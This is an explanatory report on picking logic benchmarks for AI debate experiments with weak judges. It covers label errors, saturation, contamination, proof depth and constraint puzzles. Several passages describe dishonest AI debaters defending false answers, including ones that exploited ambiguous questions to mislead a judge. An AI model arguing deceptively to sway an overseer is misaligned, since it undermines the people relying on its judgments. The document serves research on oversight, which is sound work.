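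Only LogicBench and Multi-LogiEval separate the three models by more than 3 points. On Multi-LogiEval, GPT-5.6 Sol leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 12 points, a large enough gap to make the pair worth considering as debater and judge. But GPT-5.6 Sol's answers still differ from the answer key on almost a fifth of the questions, and the experimenter would need to know whether the model or the key is wrong before running a debate.

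### How wrong labels lower the ceiling

If some of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score less than 100%. With 10% of the labels wrong, for example, it will score 90%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels.

FOLIO shows how this can happen. People wrote its premises and conclusions in ordinary English, and each conclusion is labeled "true", "false" or "unknown". The dataset also includes a *formalization* of each text, which is a translation into first-order logic, the standard notation for statements about "all" and "some". These translations are easy to get wrong. For example, a formula for "every student passed an exam" might mean that every student passed the same exam.

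Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked all 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set, which consists of 73 sets of premises and 202 conclusions. Two reviewers with training in logic each examined half the entries and then checked the other's work. They found mistakes in 117 formalizations, or 42.5%. Of these, 29 were badly formed and 88 were well formed but had the wrong meaning. The rate is high partly because a set of premises averages about six sentences, and one mistranslated sentence makes the whole entry incorrect.

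Brunello and colleagues corrected the true-or-false labels of 17 of the 202 conclusions (8.4%), so the 42.5% figure is not the share of wrong answers. A debate experiment would normally use the English text and these labels, so 8.4% is the relevant figure for it.

The audit also found that correcting the dataset raised models' measured accuracy at translating sentences into logic by 11 to 23 points. Each model received a sentence and a list of symbols, and its formula counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2% after the reviewers fixed the reference formulas and symbols, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 48.4% to 61.5%. *HyperLogic* cites the 11 to 23 point increase as an effect of corrected labels, so a reader could easily mistake it for a change in how well models answer the questions.

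With 8.4% of the labels wrong, a perfect solver would score 91.6% on FOLIO. If the errors fall evenly across easy and hard questions, a model with a true accuracy of 93% would score about 85% (0.93 × 0.916 ≈ 0.85), roughly what the three frontier models scored. Label errors could therefore explain a little over half of their distance from 100%. This estimate is rough because the 200 examples Zhang and colleagues used may have a different error rate from the validation set. Ambiguous sentences could account for some of the remaining distance, since the reviewers found more than one defensible reading in 49 of the 275 entries.

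As models improve, wrong labels make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. A model with a true accuracy of 98% would score about 90% on a dataset with FOLIO's error rate. About 8 of the 10 missing points would come from wrong labels and 2 from the model's own mistakes. An experimenter who treated all 10 points as headroom would expect debate to fix answers that were already right.

Wrong labels also distort debate results. When the answer key is wrong and a debater convinces the judge with a valid proof, the experiment records a failure. This would lower a good judge's measured accuracy the most, because a good judge would be the most likely to accept the proof.

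### Which datasets did a 2026 debate study reject?

In their online post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) list the datasets they rejected for their study of weak judges. They dropped ZebraLogic, the original ARC-AGI, Knights and Knaves, and HumanEval+ because their models had saturated them "up to label accuracy", meaning the models scored about as high as the labels allowed. They dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because too many of the labels were wrong.

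The four saturated sets cover logic puzzles (ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves), working out rules from examples of coloured grids (ARC-AGI), and programming (HumanEval+). Elasky and colleagues give no scores for the rejected sets and don't specify which of their models had saturated them. Those models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 down to the much smaller Qwen3-4B, so the list of rejected sets doesn't prove that every possible judge was too strong. The list is consistent with the near-perfect ZebraLogic scores that Zhang and colleagues found with different models.

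Label quality was especially important to Elasky and colleagues because their judges decided whether a proposed solution was right or wrong, and a bad label causes a correct verdict to be scored as an error. They kept one set of mathematics problems, AnswerBench-IMO, but only after substantially improving its labels.

The study ended up using CodeContests+ for programming, three sets of competition mathematics, and ARC-AGI-2 for logic. The stronger proposers solved 55% to 78% of the problems, so the critics had plenty of wrong solutions to find. However, ARC-AGI-2, like its predecessor, consists of grid puzzles, which don't involve drawing a conclusion from stated premises. The study's "logic" results therefore don't show how debate would work on problems like those in PrOntoQA, where a debater can prove its answer one small step at a time.

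### Better reasoning, leaked answers or practice?

Models could have improved on these benchmarks because they reason better, saw the test questions during training (contamination), or practised on similar problems. Deveci and Ataman say that it is generally unknown whether capability or contamination drives saturation. The explanation affects how useful a model would be as a debater, because a model that has memorised an answer may be unable to defend it, while one that has practised can usually produce an argument.

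Contamination is a serious possibility for fixed datasets such as FOLIO, but a weaker explanation for high scores on freshly generated PrOntoQA problems. McGinness and Baumgartner were still suspicious of the near-perfect scores, so they checked for contamination and found signs of it only in Falcon3 10B, one of the small models they had paired with a logic solver.

The models' written reasoning also suggests that they had not just memorised the answers, since a model that had could answer correctly without a correct proof. McGinness and Baumgartner checked whether each correct answer came with all the facts and rules needed for the proof. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro included them every time and o3 did so in 99.3% of cases. GPT-4 did so in only 1% of cases, because it rarely wrote any reasoning.

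Writing new test problems does not stop developers from practicing the format. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* finds that older benchmarks are more saturated, even after controlling for how widely researchers cite or report them. The paper attributes this to repeated exposure to a fixed format, which encourages developers to improve at that format whether or not any test questions leak. PrOntoQA's format has been public since 2022, and developers can use its code to generate any number of practice problems.

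Several research groups have shown that this kind of practice works. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B on another logic dataset, ProverQA, with formal checks of its proofs raised its ProofWriter score from 48.67% to 67.33%. Ordinary fine-tuning on ProverQA raised the score only to 50.22%, so seeing similar problems was not enough by itself to produce the larger gain.

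The order of training problems can also affect scores. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained small models on artificial proofs about invented categories, much like those in PrOntoQA. Some models started with easy problems and moved on to harder ones, while others trained on the full range from the beginning. With the same amount of computation, Qwen3-1.7B scored 14.3 points higher on open-world ProofWriter when it trained from easy to hard.

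Researchers also train models on puzzle benchmarks. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) used 1,575 SATBench puzzles to train models to solve logic problems with a solver, and kept another 525 for testing. These studies show that a developer could raise a model's scores on a whole family of logic problems without leaking any test questions, though they don't show what OpenAI or Google trained their models on.

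Practice on logic puzzles can create a capability gap between debater and judge as well as remove one. A debater trained on thousands of similar puzzles may solve problems that a judge without that training can't, even if the two models reason about equally well in general. This still counts as a capability gap, but the results may not apply to debates in which the debater is the better reasoner overall. The gap will also shrink if the next judge has had the same practice.

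## Do deeper proofs and richer logic restore the gap?

The older logic benchmarks require only short proofs: Arkoudas and Batzoglou give a maximum proof depth of five steps for PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, and seven for FOLIO. Experimenters can make problems harder by lengthening the proofs or by using a richer logic with more kinds of statement to combine. Either change can reopen a gap between debater and judge, but only over a limited range of difficulty, because the debater also fails when problems become too hard. Models can also fail at long tasks for reasons that have little to do with reasoning ability, and problems in a richer logic are harder to label correctly.

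### How small errors add up

Depth creates a gap because small differences in reliability compound. In the simplest model of this, a solver gets each step right with probability p, the steps succeed or fail independently, and one error ruins the proof. The chance of completing n steps without an error is then pⁿ. If an error leaves the solver guessing between "true" and "false", its accuracy is:

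pⁿ + ½(1 − pⁿ) = ½ + ½pⁿ

Suppose the judge gets 98% of steps right and the debater gets 99.9% right.

| Steps | Judge | Debater | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.2% | 99.8% | 4.6 |
| 50 | 68.2% | 97.6% | 29.4 |
| 150 | 52.4% | 93.0% | 40.6 |
| 500 | 50.0% | 80.3% | 30.3 |

The debater makes a twentieth as many errors per step as the judge, but on five-step proofs its accuracy is less than 5 points higher. The gap is widest at about 157 steps, then narrows because the debater keeps losing accuracy while the judge can't do worse than guessing.

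The number of steps that produces the widest gap isn't necessarily the best choice for a debate. At 150 steps, the judge is almost guessing and the debater is wrong on 7% of problems. At 50 steps, the gap is smaller, but the debater is wrong on only 2.4% and the judge can still solve some of the problems by reasoning.

The required depth also grows as judges improve. A judge that gets 99.9% of steps right would not fall to 68% accuracy until problems reached about 1,000 steps.

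This simplified model doesn't account for real models' ability to notice an error and go back, differences in difficulty between steps, or problems with a third possible answer, which lower the score for guessing to 33%. Its figures illustrate how a gap opens and closes, but they shouldn't be used to choose a depth for any particular pair of models.

### Do real models decline gradually or collapse?

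*Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more sudden decline. The team, which is not the one behind *HyperLogic*, found that accuracy stays fairly stable as problems become more complex, then drops sharply within a critical range. They compare this drop to water freezing.

Their measure of difficulty, the Logical Complexity Metric (LoCM), counts the logical operators in a problem as well as the inference steps. Each operator has a weight:

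- 1 for "and" or "or"
- 2 for "not", "all" or "some"
- 3 for "if ... then" or "if and only if"
- 3.5 for "either ... or, but not both"

The metric adds up these weights, adds 2 for each inference step, and takes the square root of the total. For example, a four-step problem with four rules of the form "all X are Y" contains four uses of "all" and four of "if ... then". Its raw total is 4 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 28, so its LoCM is about 5.3. Doubling the number of rules and steps raises the LoCM to about 7.5.

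Zhang and colleagues chose LoCM's weights by searching for values that tracked model accuracy. Even so, its correlation with accuracy is only about −0.4, so the metric leaves much of the difficulty of individual problems unexplained.

The study tested 16 models: four Qwen2.5 models, five Qwen3 models, four Gemma 3 models, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.1. None is a 2026 frontier model, and the Qwen and Gemma models ran in compressed 4-bit versions, which may have lowered their scores. The table gives accuracy for three of the models in nine bands of increasing complexity. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

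| Band | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 Mini's lead over Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 94.6% | 91.2% | 85.1% | 6.1 |
| 3 | 82.3% | 87.4% | 74.9% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 82.6% | 60.0% | 22.6 |
| 5 | 79.0% | 70.1% | 54.3% | 15.8 |
| 6 | 70.1% | 70.4% | 37.4% | 33.0 |
| 7 | 45.5% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 20.2 |
| 8 | 32.0% | 53.5% | 36.6% | 16.9 |
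| 9 | 34.3% | 43.5% | 33.3% | 10.2 |

"Collapse" fairly describes the results of Qwen3-14B, which lost almost 25 points between the sixth and seventh bands. It fits GPT-4.1 Mini less well, which never lost more than 12.5 points from one band to the next.

Plotting accuracy against the square root of complexity may partly explain why the drop looks sudden. If every unit of raw complexity added the same small risk of error, accuracy would fall fastest at first and then level off. On the square-root scale, the same decline would look nearly flat at first, steepest in the middle and flat again near chance. Qwen3-14B's drop looks too steep for this to be the whole explanation.

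Whether the decline is sudden or gradual, the gap between GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen2.5-7B widens and then narrows much as the simple model predicts. The two tie on the easiest problems, and the gap reaches 33 points in the sixth band before shrinking to 10. The fourth band would probably suit a debate better than the sixth, because GPT-4.1 Mini still leads by about 23 points there and Qwen2.5-7B, as judge, scores 60% alone. In the sixth band, Qwen2.5-7B is close to guessing.

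An experimenter still has to measure each model, because size is a poor guide to which one is stronger. In the fourth band, Qwen3-14B scored 84.1% and the larger Qwen3-30B scored 56.5%.

Greater complexity also makes a gap harder to remove with better prompts. An elaborate prompt that has the model reason in logical symbols raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 23 points on low-complexity problems, from 60.6% to 83.8%, but by only 8 points on high-complexity problems, from 38.6% to 46.9%. Zhang and colleagues also report that neither step-by-step prompting nor fine-tuning changed the complexity at which accuracy began to decline.

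Their strongest claim, that the collapse reflects an intrinsic limit of current models, goes further than the evidence. In their analysis of response length, the longest responses had about 415 tokens. Recent reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, so their performance may decline much later.

### Why long proofs suit debate

Debate narrows a dispute to a single step, so a longer proof doesn't necessarily give the judge more work. If a debater defends a false answer with a 150-step proof, the honest debater can point to one false step, and the judge can ignore the other 149.

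In the simple model, suppose the honest debater can find the false step whenever it has a sound proof of its own, which happens 86% of the time at 150 steps. The judge then checks the disputed step with its usual 98% reliability, and guesses if the debater has no sound proof. The judge would be right about 91% of the time (0.86 × 0.98 + 0.14 × 0.5), compared with 52% alone. At 500 steps it would still be right about 79% of the time, because it has only one step to check however long the proof is.

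This assumes that the judge acts on a valid objection, which the judge in Kenton and colleagues' PrOntoQA debates sometimes failed to do.

ProofGrid offers some evidence that checking an isolated step is easier than producing a sound proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave 24 models 15 tasks of four kinds: writing proofs, checking them, restoring hidden parts, and filling gaps. The proofs use a very simple formal notation, so a program can check every line, ignore minor slips in form, and find the first real error.

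The models often wrote proofs containing a false inference that they rejected when they saw it by itself. Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured this inconsistency with an *Epistemic Stability Index*, which compares a model's proofs with its separate judgments about what follows from what, and found that even the best models were highly inconsistent.

This is encouraging for debate, because a judge that would make a mistake in a long proof may still recognise it once a debater isolates it. If a model accepts an inference in the middle of a proof but rejects it alone, an honest debater should quote the disputed step with only the premises it relies on, while a dishonest debater would do better to surround it with correct reasoning. However, the finding concerns errors in a model's own proofs, which no debater was defending.

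ProofGrid's proof-writing scores could also help an experimenter choose a debater and a judge. On the task where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49%. On a harder task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%, although o4-mini had slightly outscored o3 on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition.

On the easier task, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads DeepSeek 3.1 by enough that the two look like a promising debater and judge. But these scores measure how well a model writes proofs, while a judge only has to decide which side is right. DeepSeek 3.1 might check proofs much better than it writes them, so an experimenter would have to measure its accuracy as a judge separately. The harder task is a poor choice for these models, since even o3 failed on more than three-quarters of the problems.

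The proof-writing tasks use propositional logic, which has "and", "or", "not" and "if" but no "all" or "some". So even a simple logic can produce hard problems if finding the proof takes some thought.

### Does a very long task still measure reasoning?

When a model fails on a very long problem, it may have reasoned badly, lost track of its steps, run out of tokens or stopped early. A 2025 dispute shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart.

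*The Illusion of Thinking*, by a team at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

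The accuracy of each model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they were mostly well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as signs of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

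Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised three main objections:

- **Some puzzles were impossible.** River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero.
- **The answers were very long.** In another replication, a model had written that it was stopping to avoid making the list of moves too long. The scoring treated this as a failure to solve the puzzle.
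- **A shorter format restored performance.** When asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

The first objection is decisive for the impossible puzzles. The second is weaker, as Lawsen partly concedes. At his estimate of 10 tokens per move, an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens and a 12-disk solution would fit within the 64,000-token limit, but most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. The third result rests on too few trials for a firm conclusion, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that models could have memorised.

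Lawsen also discusses the formula behind the simple model of compounding errors. By that formula, a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. He rejects this as proof of a fundamental limit, because it assumes that models can't recognise their limitations and adapt. The results of Shojaee and colleagues also fit poorly with a constant error rate, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

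Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation based on output length. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still struggled from about eight disks, so output limits can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the solution.

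In a repeat of River Crossing that used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which can take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of steps alone is evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

In a debate experiment, a long task could produce a gap between debater and judge in the wrong ability. A simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so a judge that fails at move 90 may understand the puzzle as well as the debater but be worse at tracking the disks. The debater's objection might correct the mistake, but that would show little about whether the judge can follow reasoning better than its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou excluded such puzzles from ProofGrid partly for this reason, and kept its problems and proofs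 to a few pages.

The debate format also limits length. A PrOntoQA step takes about 13 words to write out in full, so a 50-step proof would need about 650 words, more than the 450 that Kenton and colleagues allowed each debater. The debaters would have to find the disputed step without showing the judge the whole proof. According to debate theory, they should be able to do this, but if they failed, the reason could simply be that they had too little space.

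### What "or", "all" and "some" add

A richer logic can make a problem harder without making it much longer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing problems with similar numbers of premises. Among those with about 14 to 18 premises, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 49.6% as LoCM rose.

PrOntoQA proofs follow a single chain, but a premise containing "or" can split a proof into cases. If Tav is either a bim or a lorp, a solver may have to show that the conclusion holds in both cases. Three independent premises like this produce up to eight combinations. A weak judge may overlook a case, and the honest debater can point it out.

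Nesting quantifiers such as "all" and "some" can make individual steps harder to check. "Every bim admires some lorp" allows each bim to admire a different lorp, while "some lorp is admired by every bim" requires them all to admire the same one. The second statement implies the first, but not the reverse. A judge that confuses them can go wrong in a single step and may repeat the mistake when a debater points to that step. Extra depth avoids this problem because it leaves each step as easy to check as before.

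ProverQA is an attempt to combine richer logic with reliable labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, a theorem prover (a program that checks formal proofs) verifies the reasoning and a language model varies the English wording. The 1,500 problems take one to nine steps. In a problem in this style, Wynter has dense fur and is playful, and anyone with dense fur is either playful or soft-furred, but not both. It follows that Wynter is not soft-furred, but the premises don't determine whether other people love her.

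ProverQA's richer logic and wording did not make it especially hard for Qwen2.5-7B, the one small model with comparable scores. With step-by-step prompting, the model got 60.7% on ProverQA, 55.2% on five-step ProofWriter problems and 67.6% on five-step PrOntoQA problems. It has plenty of room to improve as a judge on all three, particularly as guessing scores 50% on PrOntoQA. But we can't tell how large the gap would be without scores for a strong debater.

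*Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) tested models on proofs from ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts such as medical terms. The models had to pick out the relevant statements, simplify them and explain why a conclusion followed. Logical complexity affected their performance more than whether the statements were in formal notation or English. The better models, such as o4-mini and Qwen3-32B, did well overall but had trouble when a proof required more than following a chain of categories.

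Irrelevant statements lowered performance more, by up to 47%. Adding them might therefore be an easy way to weaken a judge, and an honest debater could help by pointing to the relevant premises. Yang and colleagues tested mostly small and mid-sized models with a limit of 5,000 tokens, so stronger debaters may cope better with irrelevant statements.

### Starting from a formula or from a story

A generator usually starts with a logical structure and turns it into sentences. *HyperLogic* calls this *reverse construction*. It makes answers and depth easy to control, but each sentence closely follows a formula, so the solver can easily translate it back. *Forward construction* starts with a problem in ordinary language, which someone then translates into logic. The solver must decide what the text means as well as what follows from it.

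FOLIO takes the second approach, but people wrote its sentences to be easy to translate, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou find the style stilted. One of their examples asks whether a sea eel is an eel. The premises include that all eels are fish, that no fish are plants, and that everything is a plant or an animal. The premises allow a sea eel to be some other kind of animal, so they don't settle the question. Because the subject is familiar, a model could easily answer "true" from prior knowledge, which PrOntoQA prevents by using invented categories.

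HyperLogic uses forward construction to produce much harder problems. Students who had taken logic courses wrote 228 short problems in Chinese about subjects such as course selection, recruitment and security alerts. AI agents then rewrote the problems to make them harder. One agent planned the changes, two wrote the new background and questions, and another reviewed the result. None of them had to solve the problems, so the finished problems could be too hard for the agents to solve.

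The rewriting produced two datasets. HyperLogic-Base has 195 items, each with a background of about 3,300 Chinese characters and an average of 4.7 questions. The agents added branches, irrelevant clues, alternative names, and questions about what would happen if a fact changed. HyperLogic-Hard has 100 items with one question each and backgrounds of about 8,700 characters. For this dataset, the agents also linked the conditions so a solver can't break the problem into independent parts. For example, a rule might require exactly four people to qualify, where each person's eligibility depends on several other facts.

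The table gives the accuracy of seven models answering directly, averaged over three runs. A Base item counts as correct only if the model answers every question in it correctly.

| Model | Original problems | Base, whole items | Base, single questions | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8% | 77.6% | 92.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 74.2% | 88.9% | 15.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6% | 57.9% | 81.6% | 4.0% |
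| Grok 4.6 | 87.0% | 52.5% | 82.9% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9% | 51.8% | 81.2% | 9.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3% | 45.6% | 67.2% | 3.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8% | 44.6% | 73.2% | 5.0% |

On the students' original problems, the models are within 6 points of each other. On Base, whole-item scores range from 44.6% to 77.6%. Part of that 33-point spread comes from strict scoring, because one wrong answer fails the whole item. A debate would normally be about a single question, where the range is about 25 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol as debater and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro as judge, the gap would be about 19 points, and the debater would be right more than nine times out of ten. This gap between two recent models is usable without handicapping either one.

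Output limits account for some of the differences even here. GLM-5.3 reached its limit of 131,000 tokens without giving a readable answer in 99 of 585 runs. Leaving those runs out would raise its whole-item score from 45.6% to about 55%. That figure is probably too high, because the model is more likely to reach the limit on harder items. Anyone using GLM-5.3 as a judge should still check whether debate improved its reasoning or only helped it finish.

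No model scores above 16% on Hard. The judge's score has a lot of room to improve, but debaters this inaccurate can't raise it. Even a debater assigned the correct answer would often be unable to show why it was correct. Letting models write and run code raises their scores considerably, which changes the kind of advantage the debater has.

The mistakes on Base are a promising subject for debate. For every model, at least half the errors came from leaving out valid possibilities or including invalid ones, and most models left out valid ones much more often than they included invalid ones. A critic can show the judge one missing possibility, and the judge only has to check it against the rules. Defending a complete list is harder, because there is no equally short way to prove that nothing is missing.

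### The cost of reliable labels

Forward construction requires someone to work out the right answers afterwards. *HyperLogic* used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to independently translate every finished item into a formal model. Logic solvers, which are programs that search for arrangements satisfying a set of rules, then computed the answers. A human expert reviewed and corrected the translations with help from an AI agent. *HyperLogic* released only the items for which both corrected translations gave the same answers.

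Agreement between the two frontier models was not enough to establish the answer. Of the questions on which their first translations agreed, the expert found both translations correct in only 58.7%. Both needed correction in 27.0%, and the text was ambiguous in the other 14.3%. The audit of FOLIO suggests that translations by people need checking too.

The team acknowledges that some shared misreadings may have survived the review. These could favour GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the two highest-scoring models on Base, because both models also produced the translations behind the answer key. They may simply be the best models, but an experimenter planning to use either as a debater should check some of the labels independently.

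Ambiguity is a particular problem for debate because it lets the debaters argue about what a rule means. Given the rule "managers or engineers with a pass may enter", one debater can claim that managers need a pass and the other that they don't. The judge can't settle this by checking an inference, and the answer key may reflect only one reasonable reading. Kenton and colleagues saw dishonest debaters exploit ambiguous questions.

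## Do constraint puzzles restore the gap?

In a constraint puzzle, such as Sudoku, the solver must find an arrangement that meets every condition on a list. The difficulty comes from searching through the possible arrangements, so a puzzle can be hard even when its text is short and each condition is simple. When researchers released several puzzle generators in 2024 and 2025, the strongest models led weaker ones by wide margins. The best models now solve many of these puzzles almost perfectly, although some smaller models still do badly. But a gap in solving puzzles is less useful for debate than it looks, because a judge that can't find a solution may still be able to check one.

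### How the generators set difficulty

In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 logic grid puzzles. Each puzzle has N houses in a row and M attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. Every attribute has N values, one for each house. A clue might place the cook directly to the left of the milk drinker.

There are N! ways to assign the values of one attribute to N houses, so five houses allow 5! = 120. Before any clues, the attributes don't affect each other, so M attributes allow (N!)ᴹ arrangements. Five houses and five attributes allow (5!)⁵, or about 25 billion. Three houses and three attributes allow only 216.

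The generator starts with a random solution and lists clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, as long as a SAT solver (a program that checks whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold) confirms that only the original solution fits the remaining clues.

The number of arrangements is a crude measure of difficulty, since a single clue can eliminate most of them. Lin and colleagues also counted *conflicts*, the points where the Z3 solver reaches a contradiction and has to back up. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only straightforward deduction. Most models struggled with puzzles that had more than about 20 conflicts.

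In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knaves. Ben can't be a knight, because his statement would then make him a knave. So he is a knave and his statement is false, which means Ann is a knight. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a puzzle generator that controls the number of people and how deeply their statements nest "and", "or", "not" and "if".

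A puzzle with eight people has only 2⁸ = 256 combinations of knights and knaves, which means much of the difficulty comes from working out whether the nested statements are true. Random puzzles often don't have a unique solution. If Ann and Ben each call the other a knight, they could both be knights or both be knaves. Xie and colleagues estimate that only about 30% of random eight-person puzzles have a unique solution, and an experimenter has to discard the rest.

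*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) consists of puzzles made from Boolean formulas. Each formula contains variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each list alternatives, at least one of which must hold. GPT-4o turns the formula into a story, where a variable might become "Bob performs in jazz" and a clause "either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz". The solver must decide whether any arrangement satisfies every condition. Easy puzzles have 4 to 19 clauses, medium ones 20 to 30, and hard ones 31 to 50. Unlike ZebraLogic, SATBench includes puzzles with no solution.

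*SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is a broader suite of 35 tasks, including Sudoku and ciphers. Most tasks have their own generator, checker and difficulty settings. The paper caps the difficulty at the hardest setting where DeepSeek R1 or o3-mini solved a problem at least once in ten attempts. That cap reflects what models could do in early 2025, so an experimenter with a newer debater would probably have to raise it.

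Enigmata, which Jiangjie Chen and colleagues released in 2025, covers 36 kinds of puzzle, from Minesweeper to mazes. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the checkers for two of these kinds accepted only a stored solution, even when others were valid. The paper's team also removed the crosswords, which contained made-up filler letters. In a debate, a checker that accepts only one solution could mark an honest debater wrong for defending another valid one.

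### How long did the gap last?

At release, ZebraLogic separated models sharply. OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.2%. Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs for o1, which slightly inflates its score. A puzzle counts as solved only if the whole grid is right, so guessing scores close to zero on all but the smallest puzzles.

| Possible arrangements | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1's lead in points |
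|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 97.2% | 84.7% | 12.5 |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 92.1% | 28.9% | 63.2 |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 78.0% | 4.0% | 74.0 |
| 10 billion or more | 42.5% | 1.0% | 41.5 |

The lead widens and then narrows as the puzzles grow, much as it does with longer proofs. Longer reasoning probably explains much of the lead. An early version of o1 averaged about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens.

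When SATBench was released in May 2025, o4-mini led with 89.4%, but it scored only 65.0% on hard puzzles with no solution, where guessing would score 50%. The medium puzzles would have suited a debate at the time, since o4-mini scored 92.6% on them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.7%.

Knights and knaves puzzles were hard for most models in October 2024. Excluding OpenAI's o1, no model solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones. The o1 model solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles and 67% of those with 18 people.

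By about August 2026, the three frontier models in *HyperLogic* scored at least 97% on both ZebraLogic and SATBench, so ZebraLogic took at most about 18 months to saturate for frontier models, and SATBench at most about 15. Elasky and colleagues rejected knights and knaves as saturated in 2026, within about two years after Xie and colleagues published their scores.

On SATBench, models may already score as close to 100% as the labels allow. Wei and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found that the translation from clause to story was accurate in 97% of cases. In one of the errors, the clause meant that if Dr. Brown works on project 0, Dr. Brown also works on project 1, but the story gave a rule for what happens if Dr. Brown does *not* work on project 0. Such a mistake doesn't always change the answer, but it could account for some of the last few points that models lose.

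Smaller models are still far behind larger ones on constraint puzzles. In 2026, Sun and Meel tested models on 525 SATBench puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.0%. Sonnet 5 is close to the maximum score, but SATBench still separates the two models by 37 points. However, Haiku 4.5 does little better than guessing, so it may be too weak to follow the arguments. Experimenters should also check that a low score reflects poor reasoning rather than unreadable answers. Qwen3.5-9B scored 14.1%, far below chance, because fewer than a fifth of its responses contained a readable answer.

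Enigmata leaves strong models more room to improve. Sun and Meel report scores of 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, 70.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 49.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the crosswords and the two kinds of puzzle with faulty checkers make up 120 of their 1,901 test items, or 6.3%. If the faults are present in that test set, they could account for some of the points the models lost.

### Finding a solution and checking one

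A small example from Lin and colleagues has three houses. The occupants are Arnold, Eric and Peter. They drink milk, tea and water, and their hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. The clues are:

1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

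In the only solution, Peter, who gardens and drinks tea, is in the first house. Arnold, who cooks and drinks water, is in the second, and Eric, who takes photographs and drinks milk, is in the third.

Suppose the judge has to choose between two complete solutions, and the dishonest debater defends one in which the gardener and the photographer have swapped houses. The honest debater can point out that the photographer is now in the first house, which clue 3 forbids. But the judge could have found this alone by going through the six clues. The same is mostly true of larger puzzles. ZebraLogic's puzzles have about ten clues on average, so checking a completed grid is quick even when there are billions of arrangements to search.

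When a puzzle asks who lives in the second house, the judge can't look up the answer, but the honest debater can defend "Arnold" by presenting a complete grid. The judge knows that exactly one arrangement fits the clues, so a grid that satisfies all of them proves the answer. The dishonest debater can't produce such a grid with Eric in the second house. A judge that requires a complete grid and checks it therefore needs only one honest adviser and no opponent.

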